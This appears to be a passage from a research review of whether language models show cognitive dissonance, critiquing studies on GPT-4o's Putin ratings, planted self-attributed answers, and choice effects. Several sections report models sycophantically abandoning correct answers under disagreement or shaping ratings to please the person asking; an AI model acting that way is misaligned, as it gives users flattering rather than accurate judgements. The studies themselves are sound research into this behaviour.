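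Claude still seems to have some advantage in persuading itself. When the judges rated the safety of a reply on a five-point scale, Claude persuaded its copy in 74.0% of cases and the others in 37.7%, a difference of 36 points. Under pressure in general, Claude was only about 15 points more likely than the others to change its rating on that task. *Jagged Judges* suggests that Claude may be drawing on implicit knowledge of its own patterns of reasoning. GPT-5.4 was less consistent, doing somewhat better against itself than against the others on five of the six tasks in the breakdown. On the sixth, a safe-or-unsafe decision, it persuaded itself 49.5% of the time and the others 68.7%, although under pressure in general it was about as likely as they were to change its answer.

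A better test would keep the same judge and vary the model that tries to persuade it. If Claude changes its answer more often when the persuader is Claude than when it is GPT-5.4, the difference cannot be because Claude is easy to persuade in general.

The setting is also quite different from the Putin experiments. The persuaders knew the judge's verdict, tried to reverse it and could try again when an argument failed. In the Putin experiments, GPT-4o wrote a single essay before giving any rating and was not told to persuade itself. At most, the Claude results make it plausible that an essay can have more influence on a model's later rating when the model chose the arguments itself. The mixed results for GPT-5.4 are a reason not to assume that this holds for GPT-4o.

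## Whether models hold to positions presented as their own

Text can be attributed to a model by role markers or by a user's words, such as "your previous answer was 3". If a model gives an answer more weight because it is described as the model's own, then attributing an essay to the model could affect its later rating beyond the effect of the essay's content. Several experiments test whether models give more weight to answers described as their own, but they use short answers instead of essays.

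### A planted answer to a moral dilemma

The most direct test is the second of Wang and Koch's three studies. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether a young adult or a middle-aged parent of three should get a scarce hospital bed. The models answered on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the first option) to 7 (strongly prefer the second). Wang and Koch recorded each model's usual answer, the digit it gave the highest probability. They then asked the same question in a new conversation, adding a line such as "Note that your previous answer to this question was: 3", where 3 was not the model's usual answer. In other conversations, they attributed the 3 to the user or to another AI assistant.

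Nobody had actually given the planted answer, so only its attributed author changed. The line appeared in the user's message, and the model had no earlier reply to check it against.

Wang and Koch count the model as "committed" if the planted answer becomes more likely than the usual one:

*P*after(planted answer) > *P*after(usual answer)

Suppose a model normally gives 5 a probability of 0.80 and 3, the planted answer, a probability of 0.05. If the added line changes these to 0.40 and 0.45, the model counts as having committed to the 3, because 3 is now more likely than 5. If they change to 0.50 and 0.45, it does not, although the shift is almost as large. "Adopted" is a more neutral word than "committed", because the test doesn't measure whether the model will keep to the new answer.

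The table shows how often each model adopted the planted answer. In the last column, the line was only a request to consider position 3 carefully, with the answer attributed to nobody.

| Model | "Your" answer | The user's answer | Another AI's answer | "Consider position 3" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% | 90% |
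| Phi-4 | 18% | 18% | 10% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 14% | 10% | 53% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41% | 13% | 14% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% | 54% |

GPT-4o adopted the planted answer more than five times as often when it was presented as GPT-4o's own as when it was attributed to another AI. Anchoring, which *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) defines as the pull of an arbitrary starting value on later estimates, cannot explain this difference because the planted answer was the same in both cases.

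All eight models adopted an answer more often when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as another AI's. The comparison with the user's answer is less clear, because Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5 followed the user's answer and their own equally often, and the difference for GPT-5.4 was not statistically significant. If the models were only trying to please the user, we might expect them to follow the user's answer more often than their own, but no model did so to a statistically significant degree.

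The effect was much smaller in the models that Wang and Koch classify as newer, which are the last five in the table. (The label is loose, since Phi-4 came out before DeepSeek-V3.2.) They link the decline to companies' efforts to reduce sycophancy, but some of it may come from the choice of planted answers. According to their appendix, they planted only answers to which the model had originally given a probability above 0.0001. Judging by the number of trials per condition, they seem to have applied this limit to GPT-4o (145 trials) but not to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini or Claude Sonnet 4.5 (468 each, the number needed to plant all six alternatives on all 78 dilemmas). If so, the trials for these three newer models included answers to which the models had originally given almost no probability. In seven of the eight models, planted answers gained less probability the further they were from the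 usual answer, so including remote ones probably lowered the newer models' rates. This does not affect the comparison between sources within each model.

The results in the last column fit poorly with an explanation based on consistency. GPT-5.4 adopted the planted answer in 85% of trials when the user asked it to consider that position, but in only 13% when the user said the position was GPT-5.4's own. All five newer models responded more to the request than to the claim that the position was theirs. A request for an essay is also an instruction from the user, so it may influence a later rating even if the model doesn't treat the essay's position as its own.

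### The word "your"

Wang and Koch conclude that the effect of attributing the answer to the model comes from the word "your". They tested this on 20 of the dilemmas and four of the models by varying whether the line contained "your", "Note that", both or neither. The version with neither read "An earlier response to this question was: 3". Across the four models combined, removing "your" significantly reduced how often they adopted the planted answer, while removing only "Note that" did not (*p* = .21).

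This is less surprising given that "your" is the only word in the line that identifies whose answer it was. The test still rules out the possibility that the models were merely responding to the emphasis of "Note that".

The effect of the wording also differed between models. Qwen-3.7-Max adopted the planted answer in 36% of trials with "your" alone and 10% with neither phrase. GPT-5.4-mini adopted it slightly more often with neither phrase (23%) than with the full line (19%).

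GPT-4o adopted the planted answer in 81% of trials with both "Note that" and "your", 24% with "your" alone, 13% with "Note that" alone and 11% with neither. This does not establish that GPT-4o needs "Note that", because the first figure comes from 31 trials and each of the others from 120. The 31 trials are from the main experiment, which apparently left out answers that GPT-4o considered almost impossible, while 120 is the number needed to plant all six alternatives on 20 dilemmas. With "your" alone, GPT-4o adopted the planted answer in 29 of the 120 trials. If all 29 were among the 31 more plausible ones, its rate on those would be 94%, higher than with both phrases.

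The same check supports the claim about "your". With "Note that" alone, GPT-4o adopted the planted answer 16 times. Even if all 16 were among the 31 plausible cases, the rate in those cases would be 52%, well below 81%.

### Whether a planted answer survives a counterargument

Wang and Koch also tested whether a model keeps to an answer once it has adopted it. They started another conversation with the same dilemma and the planted answer, added an argument for the model's usual answer, and asked for a final choice. GPT-4o still favoured the planted answer in 26% of the trials in which it had adopted it. The figure was 27% to 31% for GPT-5.4, Qwen-3.7-Max, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, 42% for Phi-4, 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 86% for Qwen-2.5.

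The design does not support their view that a model defends the planted position "simply because it committed to it a round earlier". The second conversation didn't include the model's reply from the first, so the model had no record of having adopted a position. It had only the planted line again, now with an argument against it. The results show only that the line sometimes outweighs one or two sentences of argument.

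They also report that the source of the planted answer no longer mattered at this stage. GPT-4o kept the answer in about 24% of cases whether the line had attributed it to GPT-4o, the user or another AI. This is weak evidence, because GPT-4o had adopted another AI's answer in only about 25 trials. The description of the method is also ambiguous. The main text suggests that the second conversation repeated the attribution, but the appendix says this stage was identical for all sources. If the line always read "your previous answer" at this stage, we would expect similar rates.

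### Showing or hiding the model's real answer

A model might treat a false claim about its past differently from an answer it really gave. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used real answers in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a city, then asked for a final answer in the same conversation. Half the time, the first answer was still visible in the model's earlier reply, and the rest of the time the researchers replaced it with "xx". This comparison is not possible with people, because they remember an answer they have just given.

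Before the model gave its final answer, the researchers told it that another language model had also answered the question, and gave that model's supposed accuracy. The other model did not exist. Its advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was also "xx".

With no advice, GPT-4o changed its answer in 35.2% of cases when it could not see its first answer, and in 0.7% when it could. The researchers had made the questions hard enough that GPT-4o got only 78% right, so many answers were close to guesses. Seeing the first answer also raised the probability GPT-4o gave it by an average of 0.14 across all kinds of advice, although that answer contained no new information about the city in the question.

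Three further experiments tested explanations for this, apparently only with Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. One tested whether the model was copying its first answer without reading the question again. The researchers asked which of two numbers was even and replaced the model's answer with the wrong one. The model corrected it 74.5% of the time, so it was usually not copying. Another tested whether text in the conversation outweighs knowledge from training. The effect was about as large when the questions were about invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt, which counts against that explanation.

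In the third experiment, the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from a different language model of similar size, and the effect disappeared. The model changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. The prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which could be a reason to ignore its answer. Even so, another model's answer should, if anything, carry more weight than the model's own, because it could reflect knowledge the model didn't already have.

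Kumaran and colleagues attribute the effect to a drive for self-consistency. Their result shows that it can matter whose answer it is, which agrees with Wang and Koch's finding. But a model trained on human text could behave this way without that drive. A speaker who answers the same question twice, with nothing changed in between, usually gives the same answer, while two different speakers agree less often. A model that had learned this would repeat an answer labelled as its own and be less inclined to repeat someone else's.

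A model can show this consistency without a settled opinion. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which models had to secretly choose from ten numbered options. The instruction alone did not create a hidden choice, because every run had the same text and so the same internal state. The researchers then picked an option by random sampling and added it to the conversation. The model's later preference followed that pick in about 99% of cases.

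### When models abandon their answers

*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier work finding that models frequently drop a correct answer after a brief challenge.

Kumaran and colleagues found both tendencies in the same experiment. These are the percentages of cases in which models changed their answer after the supposed other model disagreed:

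| Model | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% |

GPT-4o almost never changed a visible answer when it received no advice, but did so in five out of six cases when the advice disagreed. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o was so sensitive to disagreement that making its answer visible could have little effect. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma and o1-preview changed hidden answers almost as often as GPT-4o did, yet kept visible ones much more often. GPT-4o seems unusually likely to abandon its own answers when something contradicts them.

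The models also gave disagreement too much weight. Suppose a model is 80% confident in answer *b*, and an adviser that is right 70% of the time chooses *a*. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence in *b* should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

In this example, Bayes' rule lowers the model's confidence by 0.17, from 0.80 to 0.63, so the model should keep its answer. With the first answer hidden, GPT-4o's drops in confidence were on average 2.44 times as large as Bayes' rule allows. A drop that size would take its confidence from 0.80 to about 0.39, and it would switch. When the adviser agreed, GPT-4o's confidence rose by about the right amount. Unless its confidence was above about 0.77, Gemma 3 12B tended to switch even when the adviser was right only half the time, which is no better than chance on a question with two options.

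A model is sometimes right to change its answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes messages that only express disagreement, such as "are you sure?", from messages that add evidence. A model should resist the first kind and respond to the second, but according to the paper, training it to resist pressure can also make it less responsive to evidence. The disagreement in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment usually contained some information, because the prompt gave the adviser's accuracy, but the models responded to it too strongly.

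Models are also more likely to change their position when more others disagree. In Wang and Koch's third study, a model gave its view on a dilemma, read arguments from three other copies of itself, and then answered again with its first view still visible. When all three copies disagreed, GPT-4o's probability for its first answer fell below one half in 43% of cases. When two disagreed and one agreed, this happened in 3% of cases. Phi-4 was much easier to sway, with corresponding figures of 90% and 56%.

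A model can therefore keep its answer in one setting and abandon it in another. Seeing its own earlier answer makes a model more likely to repeat it, and disagreement makes it less likely to. Which effect is stronger depends on the model, how confident it was and what the conversation contains. In the Putin experiments, nothing contradicted the essay before GPT-4o gave its rating. The closest comparison is the condition with no advice, in which GPT-4o kept 99.3% of the answers it could see. If GPT-4o treated the essay as its own earlier verdict, we should expect it to repeat that verdict.

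Models can also become more likely to abandon an answer when an argument against it is attributed to them. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models read an argument against an answer they had given. The argument was either unattributed or described as the model's own work from an earlier session. All seven changed their answers more often when the argument was described as their own, by 7.1 percentage points on average. The increase was under one point for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-26B, which were already near the top or bottom of the range.

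### From an answer to an essay

The line "your previous answer was 6" reports a judgement on the same question and the same scale. If a model takes the line to be true, repeating the 6 is reasonable. An essay written on request contains no rating and need not express a judgement. A lawyer can argue for a client while privately doubting the client's story without contradicting himself, but someone who rates a leader 6 and then 3 a minute later would need to explain the change. A model could be very consistent in its answers and still treat a requested essay as irrelevant to them.

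The Putin ratings suggest that GPT-4o did not treat the essay as a verdict it had already given. The favourable essays implied a rating of about 6.5, but the leadership ratings that followed averaged 4.7 and varied little, so a 6 must have been rare. By contrast, when Wang and Koch attributed planted answers to GPT-4o, it adopted 91% of them. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4o had already considered those answers possible, whereas it might never have considered a 6 for Putin, and because Lehr and colleagues told it not to base its rating on the essay. An experimenter could make a fairer comparison by telling GPT-4o, with no essay, that it had previously rated Putin 6 and measuring how far its rating moves.

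*Who Flips?* is closer to the essay experiments because it attributes an argument, rather than an answer, to the model. But a model could easily take an argument from "an earlier session" to be its sincere reasoning, whereas in the Putin conversations it could still see the request for the essay, including the hint about which side the researchers needed. Attribution also added only 7.1 points to the effect of an argument that already changed some answers without it. If essays work similarly, most of their effect would come from their content and a smaller part from the model's authorship.

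Kundu and Goswami (2025), in *AI Through the Human Lens*, tried to measure dissonance in models directly, but their test doesn't show whether findings about models' answers also apply to essays. They gave three models 200 short scenarios, such as "You consider yourself environmentally conscious, yet you frequently use single-use plastics", and asked them to reconcile the contradiction. Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, scored the replies. The models were playing an imaginary person who held the contradictory positions. The study did not take ratings before and after and had no control condition, so it could not detect a change of view.

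The scoring is also hard to interpret. Kundu and Goswami took high scores for "rationalization complexity" to mean elaborate justification, but they told Llama to give the highest score only to replies that directly admitted the inconsistency. The average scores of 2.2 to 2.4 out of 3 are therefore closer to direct admission than to the extensive rationalisation they report. At most, the test shows that these models can write a mostly coherent account of somebody's inconsistency when asked for one.

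A better experiment would keep the essay the same and change only how it is presented. One version could present it as the model's honest view, a second as the model's response to a user who asked for that side, and a third as another AI's response to the same request. A higher rating in the first version than in the second would mean that the model treats its own judgement differently from an assignment. A higher rating in the second than in the third would mean that authorship matters even for an assignment, which must be true for Lehr and colleagues' explanation to hold.

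Calling an answer the model's own had a much smaller effect on the newer GPT-5.4 than on GPT-4o, which suggests another test. If the essay effect depends mainly on the model treating the essay as its own, it should also be much smaller in GPT-5.4. If it depends mainly on the essay's content, there is no particular reason to expect the same decline.

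## Whether being offered a choice enlarges the shift

Lehr and colleagues base their claim about selfhood on the effect of offering GPT-4o a choice, since they did not vary who wrote the essay. In half of the Study 2 conversations about Putin, they told GPT-4o that it could choose which side to argue, and in the other half they ordered it to argue one side. The *choice effect* is the amount by which the essay effect grows when the writer has this apparent choice. GPT-4o showed a choice effect, which Lehr and colleagues regard as humanlike because psychologists have long reported the same effect in people. But the largest experiment on people, published in 2024, found no choice effect.

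### Why choice matters to dissonance theory

Being ordered to write an essay gives people an excuse for what they wrote, like the twenty dollars in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment. Dissonance theory therefore predicts that their opinions will change less than if they had felt free to refuse.

Darwyn Linder, Joel Cooper and Edward Jones tested this idea in 1967 by paying students a smaller or larger sum to write essays against their own views, and either letting them decide whether to write or giving them no say. The smaller payment changed opinions more among students who were free to refuse, as in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment. The larger payment changed opinions more among students who had no choice, so the dissonance result seemed to depend on freedom to refuse.

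Choice also helped to separate dissonance from simpler explanations, which Buttlar and colleagues say is partly why dissonance researchers made it central in the early 1960s. If people change their minds because they have just thought of some good arguments, it should not matter whether they volunteered to think of them. Lehr and colleagues similarly argue that a context window effect in GPT-4o would be the same with or without a choice.

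Theorists added other conditions over the years and later dropped some. A 1996 study led by Eddie Harmon-Jones, who later co-wrote the GPT-4o paper, found that people could change their opinions even when they saw no bad consequences of what they had written. Choice remained a condition in the theory, although much of the evidence for it came from experiments with about 20 people per group.

### The 2024 replication

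For *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues recruited 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They based their procedure on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, which had found a very large effect (*d* = 2.40) with only ten people per group. A journal approved the design and main analyses before the researchers collected any data.

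In most of the laboratories, students read that a university committee was considering a rise in tuition fees. Two groups also read that the committee had enough arguments against the rise and now wanted only arguments in favour. The experimenter told one of these groups to begin, but reminded the other that taking part was "completely voluntary", asked whether they were willing, and had them sign a form. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for a future committee to consider. Everyone had up to five minutes to write.

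| | Essay for the rise, with choice | Essay for the rise, without choice | Neutral essay, with choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the rise afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support since an earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

Arguing for the rise modestly increased support for it among students who were given a choice, compared with those who wrote the neutral essay (*d* = 0.26). About half of the one-point change since the earlier survey also occurred in the neutral group, so the essay cannot explain all of it.

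Having a choice made no detectable difference (*d* = −0.03, 95% CI −0.10 to 0.04). Earlier reviews had put the typical effect in such experiments at 0.5 to 0.8. Students who were offered a choice felt much freer to decline, which shows that they noticed the offer. The result did not change when Vaidis and colleagues excluded students who had refused to write the essay or had argued the wrong side.

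It is less clear from the replication why the essay changed opinions. Students who argued for the rise felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the neutral group, whether or not they had a choice. That suggests dissonance, and Willem Sleegers said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* that the essay effect "tends to support the core hypothesis" of dissonance theory. But among students who were given a choice and argued for the rise, those who felt more conflicted supported it less, the opposite of what we would expect if conflict had changed their minds. They may instead have persuaded themselves by spending five minutes thinking of reasons, as Janis and King had proposed for their speakers.

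### Replies to the replication

Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones defended the importance of choice in one commentary, and Shiva Pauer, Roman Linne and Hans-Peter Erb did so in another. Pauer and his co-authors reanalysed the data and found that students who *felt* freer to refuse had moved further towards the position they had argued in their essays, whichever instructions they had received. Buttlar and colleagues summarise the exchange.

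This is weaker evidence than the original comparison, because the experimenters assigned the instructions at random but could not assign how free the students felt. The students also reported that feeling only after giving their opinion of the fee rise, so those who had come to see some merit in the rise might have remembered writing the essay as more voluntary for that reason.

The commentators also suggest that the procedure may be outdated now that people constantly "choose" to accept website cookies just to avoid effort. If they are right, a nominal offer of choice does not dependably change people's opinions today, and we should not expect a chatbot's response to one to be a mark of humanlike behaviour. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024), a reply to the commentaries, objects that these explanations came after the results and did not follow from the theory beforehand.

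Students without a choice still rated their freedom to decline at 4.44 out of 9, so many of them did not feel compelled, and a harsher order might have produced a difference. However, the instructions resembled those in the classic experiments, which had reported large effects.

Students in the replication shifted their views whether or not they had a choice about writing the essay. Relative to the neutral group, their support for the fee rise grew by 0.53 points with a choice and 0.50 without. Lehr and colleagues, however, call GPT-4o's shift without a choice "atypical in studies of humans" and suggest that it may come from a process unlike the human one. The replication suggests instead that GPT-4o resembles people in shifting without a choice, but differs from them in shifting more with one. The preprint's main article cites the commentary by Pauer and his co-authors in support of the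 importance of choice, but does not cite the replication.

### The size of the choice effect in GPT-4o

These are the average scores in Study 2, which the researchers combined and standardised in the same way as in Study 1:

| | With choice | Without choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After favourable essay | 1.241 | 0.846 | 0.395 |
| After control essay | 0.005 | −0.100 | 0.105 |
| After unfavourable essay | −1.081 | −0.913 | −0.168 |
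| Favourable minus control | 1.236 | 0.946 | 0.290 |
| Control minus unfavourable | 1.086 | 0.813 | 0.273 |
| Favourable minus unfavourable | 2.322 | 1.759 | 0.563 |

GPT-4o's scores after favourable and unfavourable essays differed by 2.322 when it had a choice and by 1.759 when it did not. About three quarters of the gap (76%) was therefore present without a choice, and offering one added the remaining 0.563. If one unit of the score equals about as many scale points as in Study 1, that increase is a little under 0.4 points on the seven-point scales, averaged over the four questions.

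To test whether this could be chance, Lehr and colleagues used a regression with an *interaction term*, which measures how much the effect of one variable depends on another. For the conversations about Putin, their equation amounts to

score = −0.913 + 1.759 × favourable − 0.168 × choice + 0.563 × favourable × choice

Here *favourable* is 1 for a favourable essay and 0 for an unfavourable one, and *choice* is 1 if GPT-4o had a nominal choice and 0 if it did not. After a favourable essay with a choice, all the terms add up to 1.241. The last coefficient would be close to zero if choice made no difference to the essay effect. It is more than six standard errors from zero (standard error 0.090), so chance variation between conversations is not a plausible explanation.

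The researchers also tested each kind of essay against its control. Choice raised the score by 0.395 after a favourable essay but lowered it by only 0.168 after an unfavourable one. Lehr and colleagues explain that choice seems to have raised all the ratings slightly, which adds to the rise after a favourable essay and offsets part of the fall after an unfavourable one. Subtracting the control group's rise of 0.105 gives a rise of 0.290 and a fall of 0.273, which are nearly equal and both statistically significant. The control group's rise could be due to chance, since it is less than two standard errors from zero. This does not affect the figure of 0.563, which is the difference between the two unadjusted effects and does not use the control group.

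### The choice effect in the pilots

Lehr and colleagues expected no effect of choice and were surprised when one appeared in their first pilot. Their results were then mixed, so in pilots 5 to 9, after GPT-4o wrote the essay, they asked it to agree that it had, or had not, done so by free choice.

The table shows the gap between ratings after favourable and unfavourable essays, in points on a seven-point scale. The gaps are calculated from the averages that Lehr and colleagues report.

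| Pilot and question | Gap without choice | Gap with choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Putin, overall leadership | 2.36 | 3.04 | 0.68 |
| 2. Putin, vision | 0.56 | 1.08 | 0.52 |
| 3. Putin, leadership style | 3.14 | 3.26 | 0.12 |
| 4. Xi, overall leadership | 2.18 | 2.35 | 0.18 |
| 5. Xi, overall leadership | 1.03 | 1.95 | 0.93 |
| 6. El-Sisi, overall leadership | 2.00 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| 7. Putin, impact on Russia | 2.40 | 2.90 | 0.50 |
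| 8. Putin, leadership style | 2.90 | 3.03 | 0.13 |
| 9. Putin, economic effectiveness | 1.03 | 1.67 | 0.63 |

The gap was larger with a choice in all nine pilots, which would be unlikely if choice made no difference. Several differences are too small to be convincing alone, and pilots 5 to 9 had only 15 to 20 conversations for each kind of essay in each condition. Together with Study 2, the pilots are good evidence that these requests affected GPT-4o's ratings differently.

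However, the effect nearly vanished both times the question was about Putin's leadership style, and Lehr and colleagues do not know why. The ratings may have had little room to fall. In the third pilot, GPT-4o gave Putin exactly 2 in every conversation in which it had nominally chosen to attack him, and it averaged 2.02 when it had been told to attack him.

### Whether GPT-4o wrote better essays when it had a choice

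If GPT-4o wrote more persuasive essays when it had a choice, the essays themselves could explain the larger shift. To check this, Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate the writer's opinion of Putin, how positively each essay portrayed him, how clear the essay was, and how satisfying a like-minded reader would find it.

The differences were small and did not always favour the essays written with a choice. Claude rated the writer's opinion of Putin 6.55 for favourable essays written with a choice and 6.42 for those written without one. For unfavourable essays, the ratings were 1.19 and 1.05, so the essays that GPT-4o nominally chose to write were slightly less hostile. This difference should have weakened the effect of choice for these essays. Satisfaction did not differ significantly by choice for either kind of essay.

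The researchers then added all four of Claude's ratings to the regression. The interaction term fell from 0.563 to 0.528, so the differences Claude detected account for only about 6% of the choice effect.

This makes it unlikely that general quality explains the result, but the check could have missed other differences between the essays. Claude gave nearly every essay close to 7 out of 7 for clarity, which leaves little variation to adjust for. The satisfaction rating, which stood in for persuasiveness, had almost no relationship with how GPT-4o later rated Putin, so adjusting for it could hardly have changed the result. None of the four ratings measured which arguments an essay used, and an essay about economic growth might affect a later rating differently from an equally clear and flattering one about military strength.

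Swapping the essays between the two conditions would be a stronger check. An experimenter could insert the essays that GPT-4o wrote without a choice as its replies to the request that offered one, and do the reverse with the other essays. If the shift were still larger when the request offered a choice, differences between the essays could not be the cause.

### Other differences between the requests

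The two requests for a favourable essay in Lehr and colleagues' supplement differ in more than choice, though the researchers write that they kept everything else constant. When they offered a choice, they told GPT-4o that it could "freely choose", that they already had some anti-Putin essays, and that they needed more pro-Putin ones. They ended by asking for a case that Putin was "either a good or a bad leader". When they offered no choice, they told GPT-4o that it "must write a pro-Putin essay" arguing that he was a good leader, and added, "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin."

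The second request is more forceful, gives no reason, and does not invite the opposite case. Any of these differences could change how much the essay affects the later rating. Vaidis and colleagues separated choice from other differences much better. Both groups that argued for the rise read that the committee already had enough arguments against it. The groups differed only in what the experimenter said next and whether there was a form to sign.

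One difference in wording could have affected the ratings directly. The order began "In this task", but the request that offered a choice did not include that phrase. Before asking for the ratings, the researchers told GPT-4o not to base its answers on "the prior task". That instruction may have worked better when the earlier request had called the essay a task. This cannot fully explain the choice effect, which also appeared in the first nine pilots, where the researchers did not give that instruction.

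The simplest version of the context window explanation, that positive words in the prompt lead to higher ratings, does not account for the result either. The order to write a favourable essay mentions only the favourable side, so it contains more praise than the offer of choice and should have produced the larger shift. Lehr and colleagues are right that the choice effect needs further explanation.

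Readers also have reason to discount an essay written on command as evidence of its writer's opinion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of a leader's admirers and 60% of his critics would agree to a polite request to praise him. A reader of the essay should then multiply the odds that its writer is an admirer by 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. If 95% of both groups would obey an order to praise him, the resulting essay should leave those odds unchanged. The same reasoning applies to unfavourable essays, so offering a choice would enlarge the shift in both directions.

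This is close to Bem's self-perception theory, except that the inference from a chosen essay to the writer's opinion works for anyone's essay. A model could learn it from human writing and apply it without treating the essay as its own. The hint determined which essay GPT-4o would write, so its "choice" was not real evidence of an opinion, but a model that had learned the general pattern might still treat it as evidence.

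The wording could also have affected the result in an unforeseen way. Each condition repeated a single wording 150 times, so the standard error of 0.090 reflects variation between conversations, but not between different ways of offering a choice or giving an order. The pilots used somewhat different wording, which slightly reduces this concern. A more convincing test would use perhaps 20 versions of each request, including polite orders and blunt offers of choice. If polite orders produced as large a shift as offers of choice, the forcefulness of the request would explain the result better than the freedom to choose.

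### Whether GPT-4o recognised the experiment

Induced compliance is a standard procedure in psychology, and GPT-4o's training data very likely included descriptions of it and its supposed results. Vaidis and colleagues encouraged laboratories to recruit first-year students, who were less likely to have studied dissonance, and excluded 411 participants classed as aware of the study's purpose. Lehr and colleagues could not exclude GPT-4o on those grounds. Their request also hinted at an experiment by mentioning a future study, experimental subjects and "stimulus materials". GPT-4o might be reproducing what psychologists wrote about choice for 60 years, even if people do not behave that way, as the missing choice effect in people suggests.

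Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found that recognition can matter a great deal in another classic experiment, Solomon Asch's study of conformity. People in that study had to say which of several lines matched a reference line after others in the room, who were secretly working for Asch, had all given the same wrong answer. About a third went along with the group. Bose gave language models a written version in which five scripted participants answered wrongly first. Some prompts named the experiment, and others presented the same problem as an ordinary group task.

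OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt did not name the experiment, but it conformed in 83.3% of trials when the prompt did. Some of its answers gave the correct line before following the group, so it had not simply misjudged the lengths. When Bose replaced the lines with strings of invented symbols, naming the experiment raised conformity to only 39.2%, which suggests that familiarity with the textbook version contributed. Two Llama models barely conformed whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

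Bose's results apply to the Putin study only by analogy, because he did not report results for induced compliance or test GPT-4o. The experiments he completed also gave varied results. For example, naming the experiment made no difference to anchoring. The name could also have acted as an instruction, since a model may respond to the phrase "conformity experiment" as if it were a request to conform.

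However, gpt-oss-120B never conformed in trials with the textbook version of Asch's task when nothing named the task. Lehr and colleagues never mentioned dissonance to GPT-4o, so if GPT-4o behaved in the same way, the procedure alone would not be enough to make it act out the expected result. Bose did not test weaker hints, such as a mention of experimental subjects.

Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, offer a little more evidence against automatic imitation. They used Gemma 2, a Google model, to play characters in three classic experiments, including Festinger and Carlsmith's boring task. Characters run by the plain model did not change their attitudes in any of them, although its training data probably included descriptions of such famous studies. The characters changed their attitudes only when the researchers had the model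 answer a series of questions based on a psychological theory, and they had to adjust the simulations by hand to get stable results. But Gemma 2 is a different model, and it was playing invented people. The experiments also did not compare an offer of choice with an order to write an essay.

An experimenter could test more directly whether GPT-4o shows the choice effect because it recognizes the experiment. They could describe the procedure at the start, telling the model in some runs that psychologists found that choice increases attitude change, and in others that choice reduces it. If the choice effect reversed with the description, GPT-4o would be following what it had read about the experiment. If the effect stayed the same, recognition would be a less likely explanation.

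### From a choice effect to a self

Choice can matter to someone reading about an agent as well as to the agent who makes it. A reader who learns that a politician volunteered to defend a policy will usually take the defence more seriously than one the party ordered, and this effect doesn't involve the reader's own self. So a larger shift when a model is offered a choice doesn't establish that the model has a self.

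Matyas and colleagues built three kinds of character. The first followed Festinger's theory and looked for any inconsistency. The second followed Aronson's and looked only for threats to the character's idea of itself as moral or competent. The third followed Bem's and had no step for detecting conflict. After tuning, all three produced the attitude changes known from the original experiments. We therefore cannot tell from this kind of behaviour whether the process behind it includes a check against a self-concept.

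An experimenter could test whether the choice effect in GPT-4o depends on a self by giving it a description of another writer who either chose or had to write the essay. The prompt would include the essay and ask GPT-4o to predict how that writer would rate Putin. In separate conversations, GPT-4o would give its own rating after reading about the writer. If the predictions showed a choice effect but GPT-4o's own ratings did not, GPT-4o would be distinguishing the writer's position from its own, and the effect that Lehr and colleagues found would be harder to explain as a general response to volunteered text. If the other writer's choice shifted GPT-4o's own ratings as much as GPT-4o's own choice did, the effect would not depend on who chose, and the argument for a self would lose its main support.

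## Whether the model is accommodating the person who asked

GPT-4o might also have rated Putin to suit the person asking, taking a request to praise Putin as a sign that the person admired him. If this sycophancy is the whole explanation, writing the essay has no effect, and GPT-4o matches its rating to the opinion that the request seems to reveal.

*Demand characteristics* are cues in an experiment that reveal which answer the experimenter hopes for. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a paper on simulating societies with language models, cites a 1959 report by Martin Orne in which an effect appeared only in subjects who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. A researcher can detest Putin and still hope that the essay changes the rating, so a model could fit the hypothesis without agreeing with the researcher. Lehr and colleagues use the term "demand characteristics" but describe sycophancy.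 They worried that GPT-4o would assume they felt positively towards Putin and answer "in an effort to please us."

### Why training can reward agreement

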